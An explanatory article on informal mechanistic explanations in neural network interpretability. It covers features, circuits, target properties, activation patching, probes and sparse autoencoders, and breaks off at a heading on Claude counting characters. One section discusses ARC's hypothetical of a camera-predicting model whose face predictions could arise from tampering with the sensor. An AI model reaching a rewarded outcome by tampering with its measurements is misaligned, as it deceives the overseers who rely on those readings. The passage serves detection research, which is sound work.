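# Informal mechanistic explanations: how a neural network's internal features account for its performance on a task

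## What an informal mechanistic explanation is

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers called weights. An automatic training process adjusts the weights until the program does well on examples, so no programmer writes down the steps by which the trained network recognises a dog or continues a sentence. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to recover those steps. Much of their work produces informal mechanistic explanations, which are arguments, written for people to read, for why a trained network has some property, such as high accuracy on a task. To construct such an argument, researchers identify quantities inside the network, work out how the weights connect them, and trace their effects through to the output. The argument is informal because, unlike a mathematical proof, it does not rule out everything that could make the conclusion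 wrong.

### Weights, activations and attention

A network processes its input in layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, computes a new list from it, and passes it on. The list that a layer computes for one input is its activation, and each entry in the list is the output of one neuron. In the simplest design, a neuron multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds up the products, and outputs the total, or zero if the total is negative. If a neuron has weights 2 and −1 and receives 3 and 4, it outputs 6 − 4 = 2. If it receives 1 and 4, the total is −2, so it outputs zero. A neuron "fires" when its output is clearly above zero. The last layer produces one score, called a logit, for each possible answer, and the network predicts the answer with the highest logit.

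After training, a network's weights stay fixed while its activations change with every input. Olah (2022), in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, compares the weights to a compiled computer program and the activations to the program's memory while it runs. The comparison also suggests a reason to study the weights. The number of possible inputs grows exponentially with the size of the input, so nobody can understand a network by going through them all, but the weights are a finite description of what the network does on every one. People cannot read that description as it stands. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, say the strange part of the subject is that researchers can measure every number in the system exactly and still not understand the system.

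Most language models use a design called the transformer, which cuts its input into tokens (words or parts of words) and keeps a separate vector, or list of numbers, for each token's position. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) describe the standard layout as a stack of blocks, each of which adds to these vectors twice. First, an attention layer mixes information across positions. Then a small conventional network, the multi-layer perceptron, transforms the vector at each position separately.

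An attention layer consists of several attention heads that run in parallel. For each position, a head first divides a total of 1 among the positions available to it, so one position might get 0.95 and the rest share the remainder. It then takes certain information from the vectors at those positions, in proportion to their shares, and adds it to the vector at the current position. For example, if a sentence mentions Mary near the beginning and a head at the last word puts nearly all its attention on that name, the head copies information about Mary to the last word, where the network has to predict the next word. Separate sets of weights determine the shares and what information is copied, so a researcher can study one without the other.

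### Features, directions and circuits

Single neurons are often poor units for an explanation. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) studied InceptionV1, a network that sorts photographs into categories, and found a neuron that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Someone who knows only that this neuron fired can't tell which of these was in the photograph.

Researchers therefore look for features. A feature is a quantity that the network computes and uses, for example "how much this patch of the image looks like a curve" or "the largest number so far". A feature may correspond to a single neuron, or it may be spread over many. In the second case it corresponds to a direction, which is a fixed vector in the space of a layer's activations. To measure the feature's strength, researchers multiply each neuron's output by the matching entry of the vector and add up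 the results. In a layer of two neurons, the direction (0.6, 0.8) and the activations (5, 10) give a strength of 3 + 8 = 11.

Researchers have not agreed on a stricter definition of a feature, and Olah considers several. Requiring a feature to be a property of the input that a person can put into words would exclude anything the network has learned but people have not. If any function of the input counts, an arbitrary mixture such as "car or cat" is as good a feature as "car". Olah prefers to define features as the independent units into which a layer's activations decompose, but admits that this is fuzzier.

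The words "and uses" matter somewhat in the working definition. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* that a researcher can often recover information from a network's activations even when it plays no part in the network's behaviour. Language models, for instance, can encode grammatical properties that their task does not require. The common check is ablation, in which the researcher replaces part of the activations, perhaps with zero or an average, and sees what changes. A collapse in accuracy suggests that something depended on the missing part, but it does not show what that part was doing.

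Features and the weights between them make up a circuit, if together they carry out some recognisable part of the computation.

### The four parts

The field has no official template for an explanation. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) notes that researchers do not yet share a formal definition even of a "mechanistic description". Still, an explanation of this kind needs four things:

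1. A target property, the fact about the network's behaviour that wants explaining, such as "it gives the right answer on 99% of inputs of this type".
2. Features inside the network that bear on the property.
3. Relations between the features: what the weights do to one feature in producing another.
4. A trace that starts at the input, passes through the features in order, and arrives at the output.

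*A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (Rabiza, 2024) takes this pattern from philosophical work on explanation in biology and neuroscience, where an investigator first characterises a phenomenon and then works out which parts are responsible, what each part does, and how they fit together. Hu and colleagues ask for much the same in networks. They want a precise statement of what is to be explained, then evidence that the network uses the information in question, and evidence about each component's role and how the roles depend on one another. They let researchers revisit these steps and take them out of order, since a late finding can show that the researcher started with the wrong units.

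The trace is the hardest part to provide. Ayonrinde and Jaburi hold that a mechanistic explanation should give a causal chain with no unexplained gaps, so a list of components that seem to matter is not enough.

### An example: curves made from smaller curves

One layer of InceptionV1 contains neurons that respond to curved lines and edges with a radius of around 60 pixels. Each of these curve detectors prefers one orientation, and together they cover the full range of orientations. *Curve Detectors*, a companion article to *Zoom In*, reports such neurons in every vision model that its authors explored in detail. An earlier layer of InceptionV1 has cruder curve detectors, and Olah and colleagues examined how an early detector connects to a late one of the same orientation.

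Here the target property is that the late detector fires when a curve of its preferred orientation appears. The features are the early detector and the late detector, and the relation between them is a five-by-five grid of weights. The layer is a convolution, which means that the network applies the same grid at every place in the image. Each weight sets how much the early detector's output at one relative position adds to the late detector's total. Olah and colleagues found strong positive weights arranged in the shape of a curve, with small negative or zero weights around them.

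When a curve crosses the patch of image that the grid covers, the early detector fires at each point along it, because a short stretch of the curve is a small curve of about the same orientation. The weights at those points are positive, so their products with the firings add up to a large total, and the late detector fires. A curve that bends the opposite way sets off different early detectors, whose weights along the same path are negative, so it lowers the total.

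This explains only one link in the network. The trace ends at a neuron partway through InceptionV1, so explaining the network's accuracy on photographs of dogs would require continuing through many more layers. The explanation of the link itself is also incomplete. Olah and colleagues note that their grid combines two successive sets of weights but ignores a step between them that sets negative values to zero. They also say they do not understand the role of the many smaller weights.

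A later experiment gives the account some support. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) built a network by hand from the explanation's core ideas and tested it on artificial curves. Its curve neurons responded approximately as InceptionV1's do across a range of radii and orientations, so the proposed mechanism is enough to detect curves. But a hand-built copy cannot show that InceptionV1 does nothing else important with its curve neurons.

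### The anti-curve detector

*Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*, an essay from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), uses the same circuit to show what the explanation leaves out. The late detector adds up contributions from many neurons in the earlier layer, and the 25 weights connect it to only one of them. The earlier layer could also contain an "anti-early curve detector", a neuron that fires on exactly the same patches as the early curve detector but has weights of the opposite sign. Whenever the early detector added 8 to the late detector's total, this neuron would subtract 8, and the late detector would not fire. The explanation's conclusion would then be false, even though everything it says about the 25 weights would still be true.

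To prove that the late detector fires on curves, one would have to show that no other neuron, and no combination of neurons, cancels the early detector on any image. Nobody has done this. ARC observes that researchers nevertheless consider it reasonable to assume that there is no anti-curve detector as long as nobody has pointed one out. (The early detectors of opposing orientation, which do inhibit the late one, are not a counterexample. They respond to different curves.)

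The assumption is better supported here than it would be by the weights alone, because Olah and colleagues also ran the network on artificial curves, and the late detectors fired near the expected orientations. They would not have done so if some neuron always cancelled the early detector. The tests cannot rule out a neuron that cancels it only on some unusual kind of image that nobody tried.

An argument with this kind of gap is defeasible, meaning that its conclusion is open to revision if someone points out further structure. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) gives an example from arithmetic. Among the whole numbers up to N, about one in ln N is prime, where ln is the natural logarithm. Someone who knows of no connection between x being prime and x + 2 being prime can multiply the two probabilities to estimate that both are prime for about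 N/(ln N)² pairs. But if x is a prime above 2, then x + 2 is odd, which makes it more likely to be prime. This and the other known corrections raise the estimate by about 30%.

The same reasoning also gives an estimate of N/(ln N)² for pairs of primes x and x + 1. But 2 and 3 are the only such pair, because one of any two consecutive numbers is even. Someone who had not yet thought about even numbers would have been equally confident in both estimates. Similarly, an overlooked neuron could do anything from slightly weakening a curve detector's response to eliminating it, and the original argument about the detector provides no way to tell which.

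A defeasible explanation can still be tested. Olah and colleagues argue that a researcher who understands a circuit should be able to predict the effect of editing its weights, and a failed prediction counts against the explanation.

### Where interpretability sits among kinds of argument

Christiano and colleagues sort the ways of reasoning about a trained network by whether people can understand the argument or a machine can verify it, and by whether the conclusion is final:

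| | People can understand the argument | A program can check the argument |
|---|---|---|
| The conclusion is final | | Formal proof |
| The conclusion is defeasible | Interpretability | Formal heuristic argument |

The empty cell is also empty in the original. A formal proof is one that a program can check step by step, and one valid proof settles the question for good. A formal heuristic argument, as Christiano and colleagues use the term, can be overturned, but it is precise enough for a program to turn it into a best guess and revise that guess when it receives further arguments. No satisfactory version existed when they wrote. Interpretability offers neither kind of argument, so a person has to judge whether an explanation is convincing, and may have to change their mind later.

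They doubted both established options. They were unsure whether every network works in a way that people can understand, or what "understanding" a network means. They also thought formal proof might be out of reach even for very simple properties of very small networks. Researchers have since tried to move informal explanations into the right-hand column. Some turn them into compact proofs, which establish a bound on a network's performance in far fewer steps than checking every input. Others use them to calculate estimates based on the presumption of independence, which treats two quantities as unrelated by default until there is a reason not to.

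### Influential inputs, test scores and prediction

A list of influential inputs can look like an explanation of a network's behaviour. A saliency map, for example, highlights the pixels of a photograph that best predict the network's answer, which for a picture of a bicycle might be the rims of the wheels. But the map does not show whether the network assembles the rims from curves or picks up on something else in the same place. It also applies only to that picture, or at most to very similar ones. Rabiza accepts that such methods help to find the parts of a mechanism but doubts that they give a complete explanation on their own. Ayonrinde and Jaburi do not count statistical relevance alone as a mechanistic explanation, because a correlation like the one between hot weather and ice cream sales does not give a chain of causes.

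The other is a test score. High accuracy is a typical target property, so it needs explaining, and networks can reach the same score in different ways. For example, in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers to accept or reject strings of parentheses, using training strings on which two rules always agreed. Under the counting rule, a string is acceptable if it has as many opening as closing parentheses. The nesting rule also requires that, reading from the left, the closing parentheses never outnumber the opening ones. All 270 networks reached at least 99% accuracy on new strings of the same type.

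Li and colleagues then tried strings on which the rules disagree, such as `)(`, which has as many opening as closing parentheses but closes one too many before the end. Some networks accepted nearly all of these strings, as the counting rule predicts, while others mostly rejected them, as the nesting rule predicts. A small third group based their answers on whether the first symbol was an opening parenthesis. These networks cannot have been relying on that shortcut for familiar strings, because it would have given many wrong answers.

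So the explanation "the network counts parentheses" would have fitted the ordinary test results of every network in the study, including those that turned out to follow the nesting rule. This is why researchers distinguish an explanation's agreement with a network's outputs from its faithfulness, which is how closely it matches what the network computes to produce those outputs.

It is also the main reason for wanting an explanation. A test score only measures performance on inputs like those in the test. Christiano and colleagues worry that running a network on examples is a poor way to estimate rare failures or predict behaviour on new kinds of input, and hope that reasoning about its internals could work better. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) makes a similar case for situations where labelled test data are scarce, but acknowledges that current methods struggle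 to detect such failures in advance.

Li and colleagues had some success predicting, from familiar strings alone, whether a network would apply the nesting rule to unfamiliar ones. They looked for attention heads that distinguish positions where closing parentheses outnumber opening ones from other positions. Networks with such heads usually applied the nesting rule to the unfamiliar strings. But when Li and colleagues ablated the heads, they found that some types had been suppressing the rule. The presence of the heads was a good predictor, but the obvious explanation, that the heads carry out the rule, was backwards for those types.

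## Choosing the property to be explained

The 270 parenthesis networks all did well on one set of strings but gave conflicting answers on another. So the question "why does this network do well?" has no definite answer until researchers specify the inputs and what counts as doing well. They also need a point of comparison, because 60% could be an excellent score on one task and worse than guessing on another. These choices, made before the analysis, affect which parts of the network look important.

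### An average score over stated inputs

Many target properties fit one mathematical form. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, write it as an expected score:

E[f(label, M(input))], where the pair (label, input) comes from D

Here M(input) is the network's output, a list of logits, and the label is the correct answer. The function f maps the two to a numerical score for that input. D is a probability distribution over inputs, and E averages the score over D, so common inputs count more than rare ones.

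For accuracy, f is 1 if the right answer has the highest logit and 0 otherwise. A network that gets 97 of 100 equally likely inputs right has an expected score of 0.97. Swapping the 1 and the 0 gives the error rate, 0.03. For a logit difference, f is the logit of the right answer minus the logit of a chosen wrong answer, so it shows which of the two is higher and by how much.

A much-studied task for language models is to continue sentences like "After Mary and John reached the station, John handed a ticket to". The right answer is "Mary", and the logit difference is Mary's logit minus John's. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) gives an average difference of about 3.5 on this task. The model's probabilities are proportional to e raised to the logit, so a difference of 3.5 makes the right name about e^3.5, or 33, times as likely as the wrong one.

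The distribution can also single out a behaviour. In Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing*, a method for testing explanations, researchers again explain the average of a function over a dataset. To study how a model repeats pairs of words, for example, they can keep only prompts that contain some pair AB and end with another A, and score how well the model predicts B.

### What to compare it with

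Gross and colleagues trained 151 small transformers to output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. Their average accuracy was 99.92% when every sequence was equally likely. Guessing at random would be right 1.6% of the time, always answering 63 would be right 6.1% of the time, and repeating the last number would be right 25.8% of the time. Showing only that a network repeats one of its inputs, with no preference for large ones, would therefore leave most of its accuracy unexplained.

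There also has to be some success to explain. In *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-2 Small, an early language model, got 92% of the name sentences right and essentially none of the additions, so it would be pointless to ask which parts of it make addition work.

Experiments on a network's internals need a second kind of baseline, a comparison input. In activation patching, researchers run the network on two prompts and copy part of its activations from one run into the other to see how much the answer changes. Mueller and colleagues point out that the comparison prompt largely defines the task. If the comparison prompt replaces a name with a random one, researchers are studying how the network prefers the right name to a random name, which is different from how it produces the right name.

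Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, found that the choice of comparison prompt affected which attention heads patching identified in GPT-2 Small. Earlier work had identified three heads that copy the right name to the end of the sentence. Patching missed most of these heads when Zhang and Nanda changed the second "John" to "Mary" in the comparison prompt. When they changed "Mary" and the first "John" instead, almost every version of the method found all three. They suggest that the two comparisons trace different information through the network.

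### The structure of the task and the performance of the network

Some facts about a task are true whether or not anyone has trained a network on it. The largest of 3, 41, 7 and 20 is 41, whatever order they come in. Modular addition is addition on a clock face, so on a twelve-hour clock 9 + 5 gives 2, and adding 5 turns the hand through five-twelfths of a circle. A network's accuracy on either task depends on its weights, and a network could find the maximum correctly for one order of the four numbers but not for another.

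The structure of the task is still a good source of guesses about features. If order is irrelevant, the network may not need information about position. Gross and colleagues checked this by zeroing the part of the attention calculation that depends on the other tokens' positions, and average accuracy went from 0.9992 to 0.9993. Someone who thinks of modular addition as rotating a clock hand will look for the sines and cosines of angles, since these give the hand's position.

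But, as with the parentheses, we can't infer a network's method from the task alone. A network could find a maximum by going through the list and remembering the largest number so far, or by comparing all the numbers at once. A network that adds on a twelve-hour clock might have memorised all 144 sums. Someone who looks only for rotations may find some trace of them and stop before checking for memorisation.

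Rumana, in *Explaining Mechanism-Task Fit in Neuroscience*, describes a related problem in David Marr's account of the retina. Certain retinal cells fire most strongly at edges, and Marr inferred partly from this that their task is to detect edges. He then worked out an efficient mathematical solution to that task and devised a circuit of cells that could approximate it, without direct evidence that the cells were wired that way. Rumana worries that the task and the mechanism become too easy to fit together when researchers infer each from the other, but does not call this reasoning viciously circular.

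Rumana's remedy is a task that the experimenter defines independently. For example, when a speaker plays a sound in the dark, a barn owl responds correctly if it turns its gaze to the speaker. This standard doesn't depend on how the owl's brain works. Networks that learn to find the largest number have the same advantage, because the right answers exist before anyone examines the weights. A general language model is a harder case because it learned to predict text of all kinds, and "completing sentences with the right name" is researchers' description of a small part of what it does.

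### A smiling face on camera

Even when the score and the inputs are settled, two different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour. ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* considers a model that predicts what a camera will record and often predicts a smiling human face. The model might represent a person standing in front of the camera and calculate how light reflects off them, or it might represent someone tampering with the camera to make it show a picture of a face.

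Suppose f is 1 when the predicted image contains a smiling face and 0 when it doesn't. An image with a smiling face then scores 1 whether or not a person is really there. An explanation of how the last few layers draw eyes and a mouth could account for the average score very well but be useless for telling whether a person is there. ARC therefore requires explanations to be "sufficiently specific" to distinguish the two cases.

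ARC uses a deliberately oversimplified example in which a neuron fires when a person is in front of the camera and causes the model to predict a face. If the explanation relies on this neuron, then any face the model predicts while the neuron is inactive must have some other cause. ARC does not expect to find such a convenient neuron. The information might instead lie along a direction in activation space or in some complicated function of the activations, which researchers would have to find.

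ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* explains that the weights determine what a model does however they came about, so a mechanistic explanation should refer only to the weights and the inputs. An explanation that the model predicts faces because its training footage contained them is therefore unhelpful. Choosing which inputs to explain can help, and ARC proposes explaining the model's behaviour on a dataset without tampering, then checking whether the same explanation applies to each new case.

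In another version of the example, the cameras watch a diamond in a vault. A robber swaps the diamond for an atom-for-atom replica. The images stay the same, but not for the usual reason, which is that a stable arrangement of atoms stayed where it was.

It is an open question whether researchers can always separate two mechanisms like these. ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* draws an analogy with the Fermat test, a quick check that every prime number passes but so do a few composite numbers, such as 561 = 3 × 11 × 17. If a network had learned only this test, it would treat 561 like a prime, and nothing inside it might mark the difference. ARC had no strong argument that researchers can always draw the distinction efficiently, and no convincing counterexample.

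### How the choice changes which parts matter

A hypothetical network chooses between a right answer and a wrong one. Its logit difference is the sum of contributions from three parts, A, B and C. On ordinary inputs they contribute 5, 1 and −2, for a total of 4. On unusual inputs they contribute −1, 4 and −2, for a total of 1. Both totals are positive, so the network is right on both kinds of input.

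The table gives the effect of ablating each part by setting its contribution to zero, first when 99% of inputs are ordinary and then when half are.

| | Accuracy, 99% ordinary | Accuracy, 50% ordinary | Mean logit difference, 99% ordinary | Mean logit difference, 50% ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole network | 100% | 100% | 3.97 | 2.5 |
| Without A | 1% | 50% | −0.97 | 0.5 |
| Without B | 99% | 50% | 2.94 | 0 |
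| Without C | 100% | 100% | 5.97 | 4.5 |

If the target property is accuracy on mostly ordinary inputs, A accounts for nearly all of it, and an explanation could leave out B and miss one percentage point. With the same weights but an even mixture of inputs, B matters as much as A. Part C never changes an answer, so an explanation of accuracy need not mention it. But removing C from the same network shifts the mean logit difference by 2, which on mostly ordinary inputs is about twice the effect of removing B.

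The largest-number transformers have something like a part B. Gross and colleagues found that the weights for copying a number to the output are unreliable for numbers below about seven. This hardly matters under the uniform distribution, because all four numbers are that small in only about 0.01% of sequences. If every input consisted of small numbers, this unreliability would be one of the first things to investigate.

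GPT-2 Small has two attention heads that act something like part C, lowering the model's preference for the right name. Zhang and Nanda found both when they scored patching by logit difference, but only one when they scored it by the probability of the right name. Their comparison prompt had already reduced that probability to 0.03 on average, so restoring a harmful head could lower it by at most another 0.03, barely distinguishable from the ordinary variation between heads. The score also mattered when they studied how the larger GPT-2 XL recalls facts about a subject such as the Eiffel Tower. The last token of the subject had 4.33 times the effect of the middle tokens when measured by probability, but only 1.22 times when measured by logit difference.

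Zhang and Nanda generally recommend the logit difference. If a head raises the logits of all names equally, subtracting one name's logit from another's cancels the increase, so the head is not mistaken for part of the mechanism that chooses between them. According to *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024), a component that adds 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting point. The same guide describes accuracy as better suited to confirming an explanation than to searching for one, because accuracy does not change until an answer flips.

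Whether part C belongs in the explanation depends on the purpose. Mueller and colleagues separate two aims that researchers often conflate. One is to find the components that help performance, which suits someone who wants to know what makes the network succeed. The other is to find every component with a strong effect, good or bad, which suits someone who wants to know the whole algorithm.

Changing the distribution can also produce circuits whose differences mean very little. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) automatically searched for circuits in five language models on a simple copying task, varying only how common the tokens were in the training data. The 75 circuits they found looked specialised for common or rare tokens. But connections found only in one group's circuit generally worked for the other groups too, and in the four larger models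 a shared core recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The same tests detected a real difference in small transformers that used separate components for two rules. So if two distributions yield different circuits, researchers should test each circuit on the other distribution before concluding that the network has two mechanisms.

### Rare failures and late choices

An average can hide rare failures. If a network fails on one input in a million, its accuracy is still 99.9999%, and an explanation of that figure can omit the failure. Judging an explanation by its average agreement with the network can likewise hide rare inputs on which the two disagree.

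uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, examined a published circuit for the name sentences. They kept the circuit's activations, replaced everything else with activations from other sentences, and measured how far the output probabilities moved from those of the full network. Their measure, the KL divergence, is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical. Over a million pairs of sentences it averaged 5.15, but the worst case was 14.64, and the worst cases often involved a romantic object such as a kiss or a necklace. They suspect that parts of the network outside the circuit become active only in such contexts. This was a harsher test than the original one, since the replacement sentences could also differ in object and place. Even so, a circuit for a similar task, choosing a later year, held up much better. In its ten worst cases, its top answer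 still matched the full network's.

One response is to target the bad cases by replacing the mean with the 99.9th percentile, the level that only one case in a thousand exceeds. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso calculate that about 31,000 independent samples are enough to put an upper limit on this percentile with 99.9% confidence. To study rarer failures, researchers need a distribution that deliberately includes more of them, which is only possible if someone already suspects where they are.

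The other danger is choosing the property after looking at the network. Suppose a network has 10,000 neurons, and each irrelevant one has a 1-in-1,000 chance of appearing to track the right answer on a small test set. About ten will do so by luck. A researcher who picks one of them and tries to explain "why the network is right when this neuron fires" will easily find evidence. Dropping inputs that don't fit the explanation from the distribution has a similar effect, because the explanation is then tested only on inputs that do fit.

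In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) note recent calls for interpretability claims to be falsifiable and reproducible. Claims are easier to test and reproduce when researchers fix the score, the inputs and the comparison in advance. Mueller and colleagues fix the comparison input for every example in their benchmark. They also keep a private test set, in which the name sentences use names and objects that do not appear in the public training and test data. Researchers often have good reasons to revise the property as they learn more about a network, but they can still test the revised explanation on inputs they did not use in the revision.

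## Finding features and directions inside the network

Once researchers have settled on the property to explain, they need to find features to build the explanation from. Every search method starts from either the network's weights or its activations on chosen inputs, and produces candidates that still need testing. Individual neurons are the obvious candidates, but they often fail.

### More features than neurons

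Some features correspond to single neurons. Olah suggests this is because the step that sets negative values to zero acts on each neuron separately, which makes a neuron a convenient place to store one quantity, much as a byte is in a computer whose processor works on bytes. But many neurons respond to unrelated things, like the one that responds to both cat faces and car fronts. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* describes a neuron in a small language model that is active for academic citations, English dialogue, Korean text and HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to a website).

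The usual explanation is superposition, which means that a layer represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, write the hypothesis as

x = a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + … + aₘfₘ

Here x is an activation, the f's are fixed directions, and the a's are the features' strengths. There are many more directions than entries in x, but on any one input almost all the strengths are zero.

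For example, a vector of two numbers can hold three features if their directions are 120 degrees apart: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). If only feature 1 is present, with strength 10, the vector is (10, 0). Measuring it along the three directions gives 10, −5 and −5, and treating negative readings as zero recovers the correct strengths. If features 1 and 2 both have strength 10, the vector is (5, 8.7) and the readings are about 5, 5 and −10, so the right features show up at half their strength. If all three have strength 10, they cancel to (0, 0) and can't be recovered. Superposition therefore works only when few features are present at once. This is plausible for language, since features such as Korean text or web servers are absent from most sentences.

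The example also shows why single neurons are hard to label. The first number in the vector is 10 when only feature 1 is present and −5 when only one of the other two is present. It helps represent all three features, so no single label fits it.

### Candidates from the weights

Features found in the weights don't depend on which examples researchers choose, but the raw sizes of the weights can mislead. Suppose a neuron has incoming weights of 0.1 and 0.2 and an outgoing weight of 50. Multiplying the incoming weights by 10 and dividing the outgoing weight by 10 gives 1, 2 and 5, and the network's outputs stay the same. (If the neuron also adds a constant, that must be multiplied by 10 too.) Researchers can rescale every neuron to a common standard before comparing weights, for example by making the squares of its incoming weights add up to 1.

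Researchers can look for groups of neurons that are nearly isolated from the rest. In a recurrent network, which feeds its activations back into itself at each step, the weights among neurons 1 to 3 and among neurons 4 to 6 might be around 2, while no weight between the two groups exceeds 0.01. Each group then probably does a separate job. Finding such groups by eye is realistic only for very small networks, such as those in ARC's *AlgZoo*, which have between 8 and 1,408 weights and learn tasks like finding the second-largest number in a sequence.

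For larger tables of weights, researchers can use the singular value decomposition, which rewrites a table as a sum of separate channels. Each channel measures the input along one direction, multiplies the result by a number called the singular value, and writes it out along another direction. For example, a layer might have weights (5, 4) for its first output and (4, 5) for its second. All four weights are large, so each input strongly affects both outputs. But the input (1, 1) produces (9, 9), while (1, −1) produces only (1, −1). The layer has one channel for the sum of its inputs, with singular value 9, and one for their difference, with singular value 1. The sum is therefore a better candidate for a feature than either input.

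The channels of a table are always at right angles to one another, but superposed features cannot all be. A strong channel may also carry nothing in practice if no real input has a component along it.

When the inputs have a natural order, like the whole numbers from 0 to 112, a Fourier transform may reveal more. A researcher plots each neuron's weights against the numbers and rewrites the curve as a sum of waves. If a few frequencies account for nearly all of every curve, the network probably represents a number as a position on a circle, as researchers found in networks that learned modular addition. A researcher who uses the transform is guessing that circles matter, so the method works best when the task gives some reason to expect them.

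### Candidates from the activations

A linear probe starts from labelled examples. To look for a feature for French, a researcher might run the network on French and English sentences, record one layer's activations, and search for a direction that separates the two groups. The simplest way is to subtract one group's average activations from the other's.

Suppose the layer has three neurons. Two French sentences produce the activations (4, 1, 3) and (6, 1, 5), and two English sentences produce (1, 1, 1) and (3, 1, 1). The averages are (5, 1, 4) and (2, 1, 1), so the candidate direction is their difference, (3, 0, 3). The probe scores a sentence by multiplying each activation by the matching entry of the direction and adding the results. The French sentences score 21 and 33, and the English ones score 6 and 12. A new sentence with activations (5, 2, 3) scores 24. The probe classifies it as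 French because 24 is above 18, the midpoint between the two groups' average scores.

Researchers usually find the direction by logistic regression, which adjusts the probe's weights until its predicted probabilities fit the labels as well as possible. They then check it on examples they held back. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) scores probes by the AUC, the chance that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. The AUC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect probe. Probes take little compute and are easy to check, but they only find what the researcher thought to label.

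Principal component analysis needs no labels. It finds the direction along which a set of activations varies most, then the direction of greatest variation at right angles to the first, and so on. If a few of these directions, called components, account for nearly all the variation, researchers can concentrate on those. But a layer has no more components than neurons, so the method cannot separate features in superposition. The largest variation may also be unrelated to the target property.

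### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that researchers train to copy a layer's activations by way of a long list of directions, called its dictionary. It may use only a few of them for any one activation. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, give the two steps as

z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

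In the first step, the encoder turns the activation h into a list z of feature strengths. The function σ removes negative values, so most strengths end up at zero. In the second, the decoder multiplies each strength by that feature's direction, a column of W_dec, and adds up the results to get the copy ĥ. The b's are constants. Training adjusts all these numbers to make the average of the following loss as small as possible:

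‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + …)

The first term is the squared error of the copy. The second is a penalty for using features, and λ sets its size.

Suppose h is (3, 4) and λ is 0.1. A dictionary with only the two neurons' directions, (1, 0) and (0, 1), needs strengths of 3 and 4 to copy h perfectly, so the loss is 0.7. A dictionary with the direction (0.6, 0.8) needs only one feature of strength 5, so the loss is 0.5. If many activations lie along (0.6, 0.8), training will therefore tend to find that direction. The penalty also makes the features a little too weak, because a strength of 4.95 gives a slightly lower loss than 5. Newer designs avoid this. TopK autoencoders, for instance, drop the penalty and keep a fixed number of the largest strengths.

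After training, researchers collect the texts on which each feature is strongly active, and a person or a language model proposes a label. Anthropic's *Towards monosemanticity* (2023) used the method to break down a layer of 512 neurons in a small transformer into more than 4,000 features. The method suits superposition because the dictionary can contain many more features than the layer has neurons, and its directions need not be at right angles.

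A transcoder approximates the input–output map of a network component, according to *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies. For example, it can take the input x of a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) and learn to produce the MLP's output through a sparse list of features. In the simplest version, the loss is the same as a sparse autoencoder's except that the error term is ‖MLP(x) − ŷ‖², where ŷ is the transcoder's output.

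Transcoders are useful for explanations because each feature connects a direction it reads from a component's input to a direction it writes to the component's output. Researchers can then follow weights from feature to feature, as they do in attribution graphs of large language models. But a transcoder could match a component's outputs while computing them differently.

### When a direction deserves its name

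All these methods can produce a direction that looks like "the feature for X". To justify the name, researchers need evidence that the direction is active when X holds and inactive otherwise, and that later layers use it.

Lamsiyah and colleagues grade the evidence for a feature's description. They count a label as weakly supported if it rests only on selected examples that activate the feature. Correct predictions about new positive and negative examples are stronger evidence, and tests on hard negatives, which resemble the labeled concept but are not instances of it, are stronger still. For a feature labeled "Arabic", hard negatives could include Persian text, which uses nearly the same alphabet.

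Even a low rate of firing on inputs that lack a feature matters, because most features are rare. Suppose a direction fires on 95% of Arabic passages and 1% of others, and one passage in a thousand is Arabic. Among 100,000 passages, it will fire on 95 Arabic ones and 999 others, so more than nine in ten firings will be on passages that aren't Arabic.

A sparse autoencoder's features can also fail to activate when the concept they represent is present, so an inactive feature does not prove that the information is absent. In feature splitting, the dictionary divides a concept among several narrower features. In feature absorption, a specialised feature takes over part of a broader one's role. For example, if a feature for birds also encodes "animal", the general animal feature may not activate on sentences about birds.

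To find out whether later layers use a feature, researchers change its strength and watch the output. The change needs some care, because a sparse autoencoder's copy is never perfect. If researchers replace the activation with an edited copy, they also remove whatever the copy left out. Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend adding only the difference to the original activation,

h′ = h + W_dec(z′ − z)

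where z′ is the edited list of strengths. Even then, as they point out, a predicted change in the output shows what the edit did, and it takes more evidence to show that the unedited network computes its answer in the same way.

### How a Claude model counts characters

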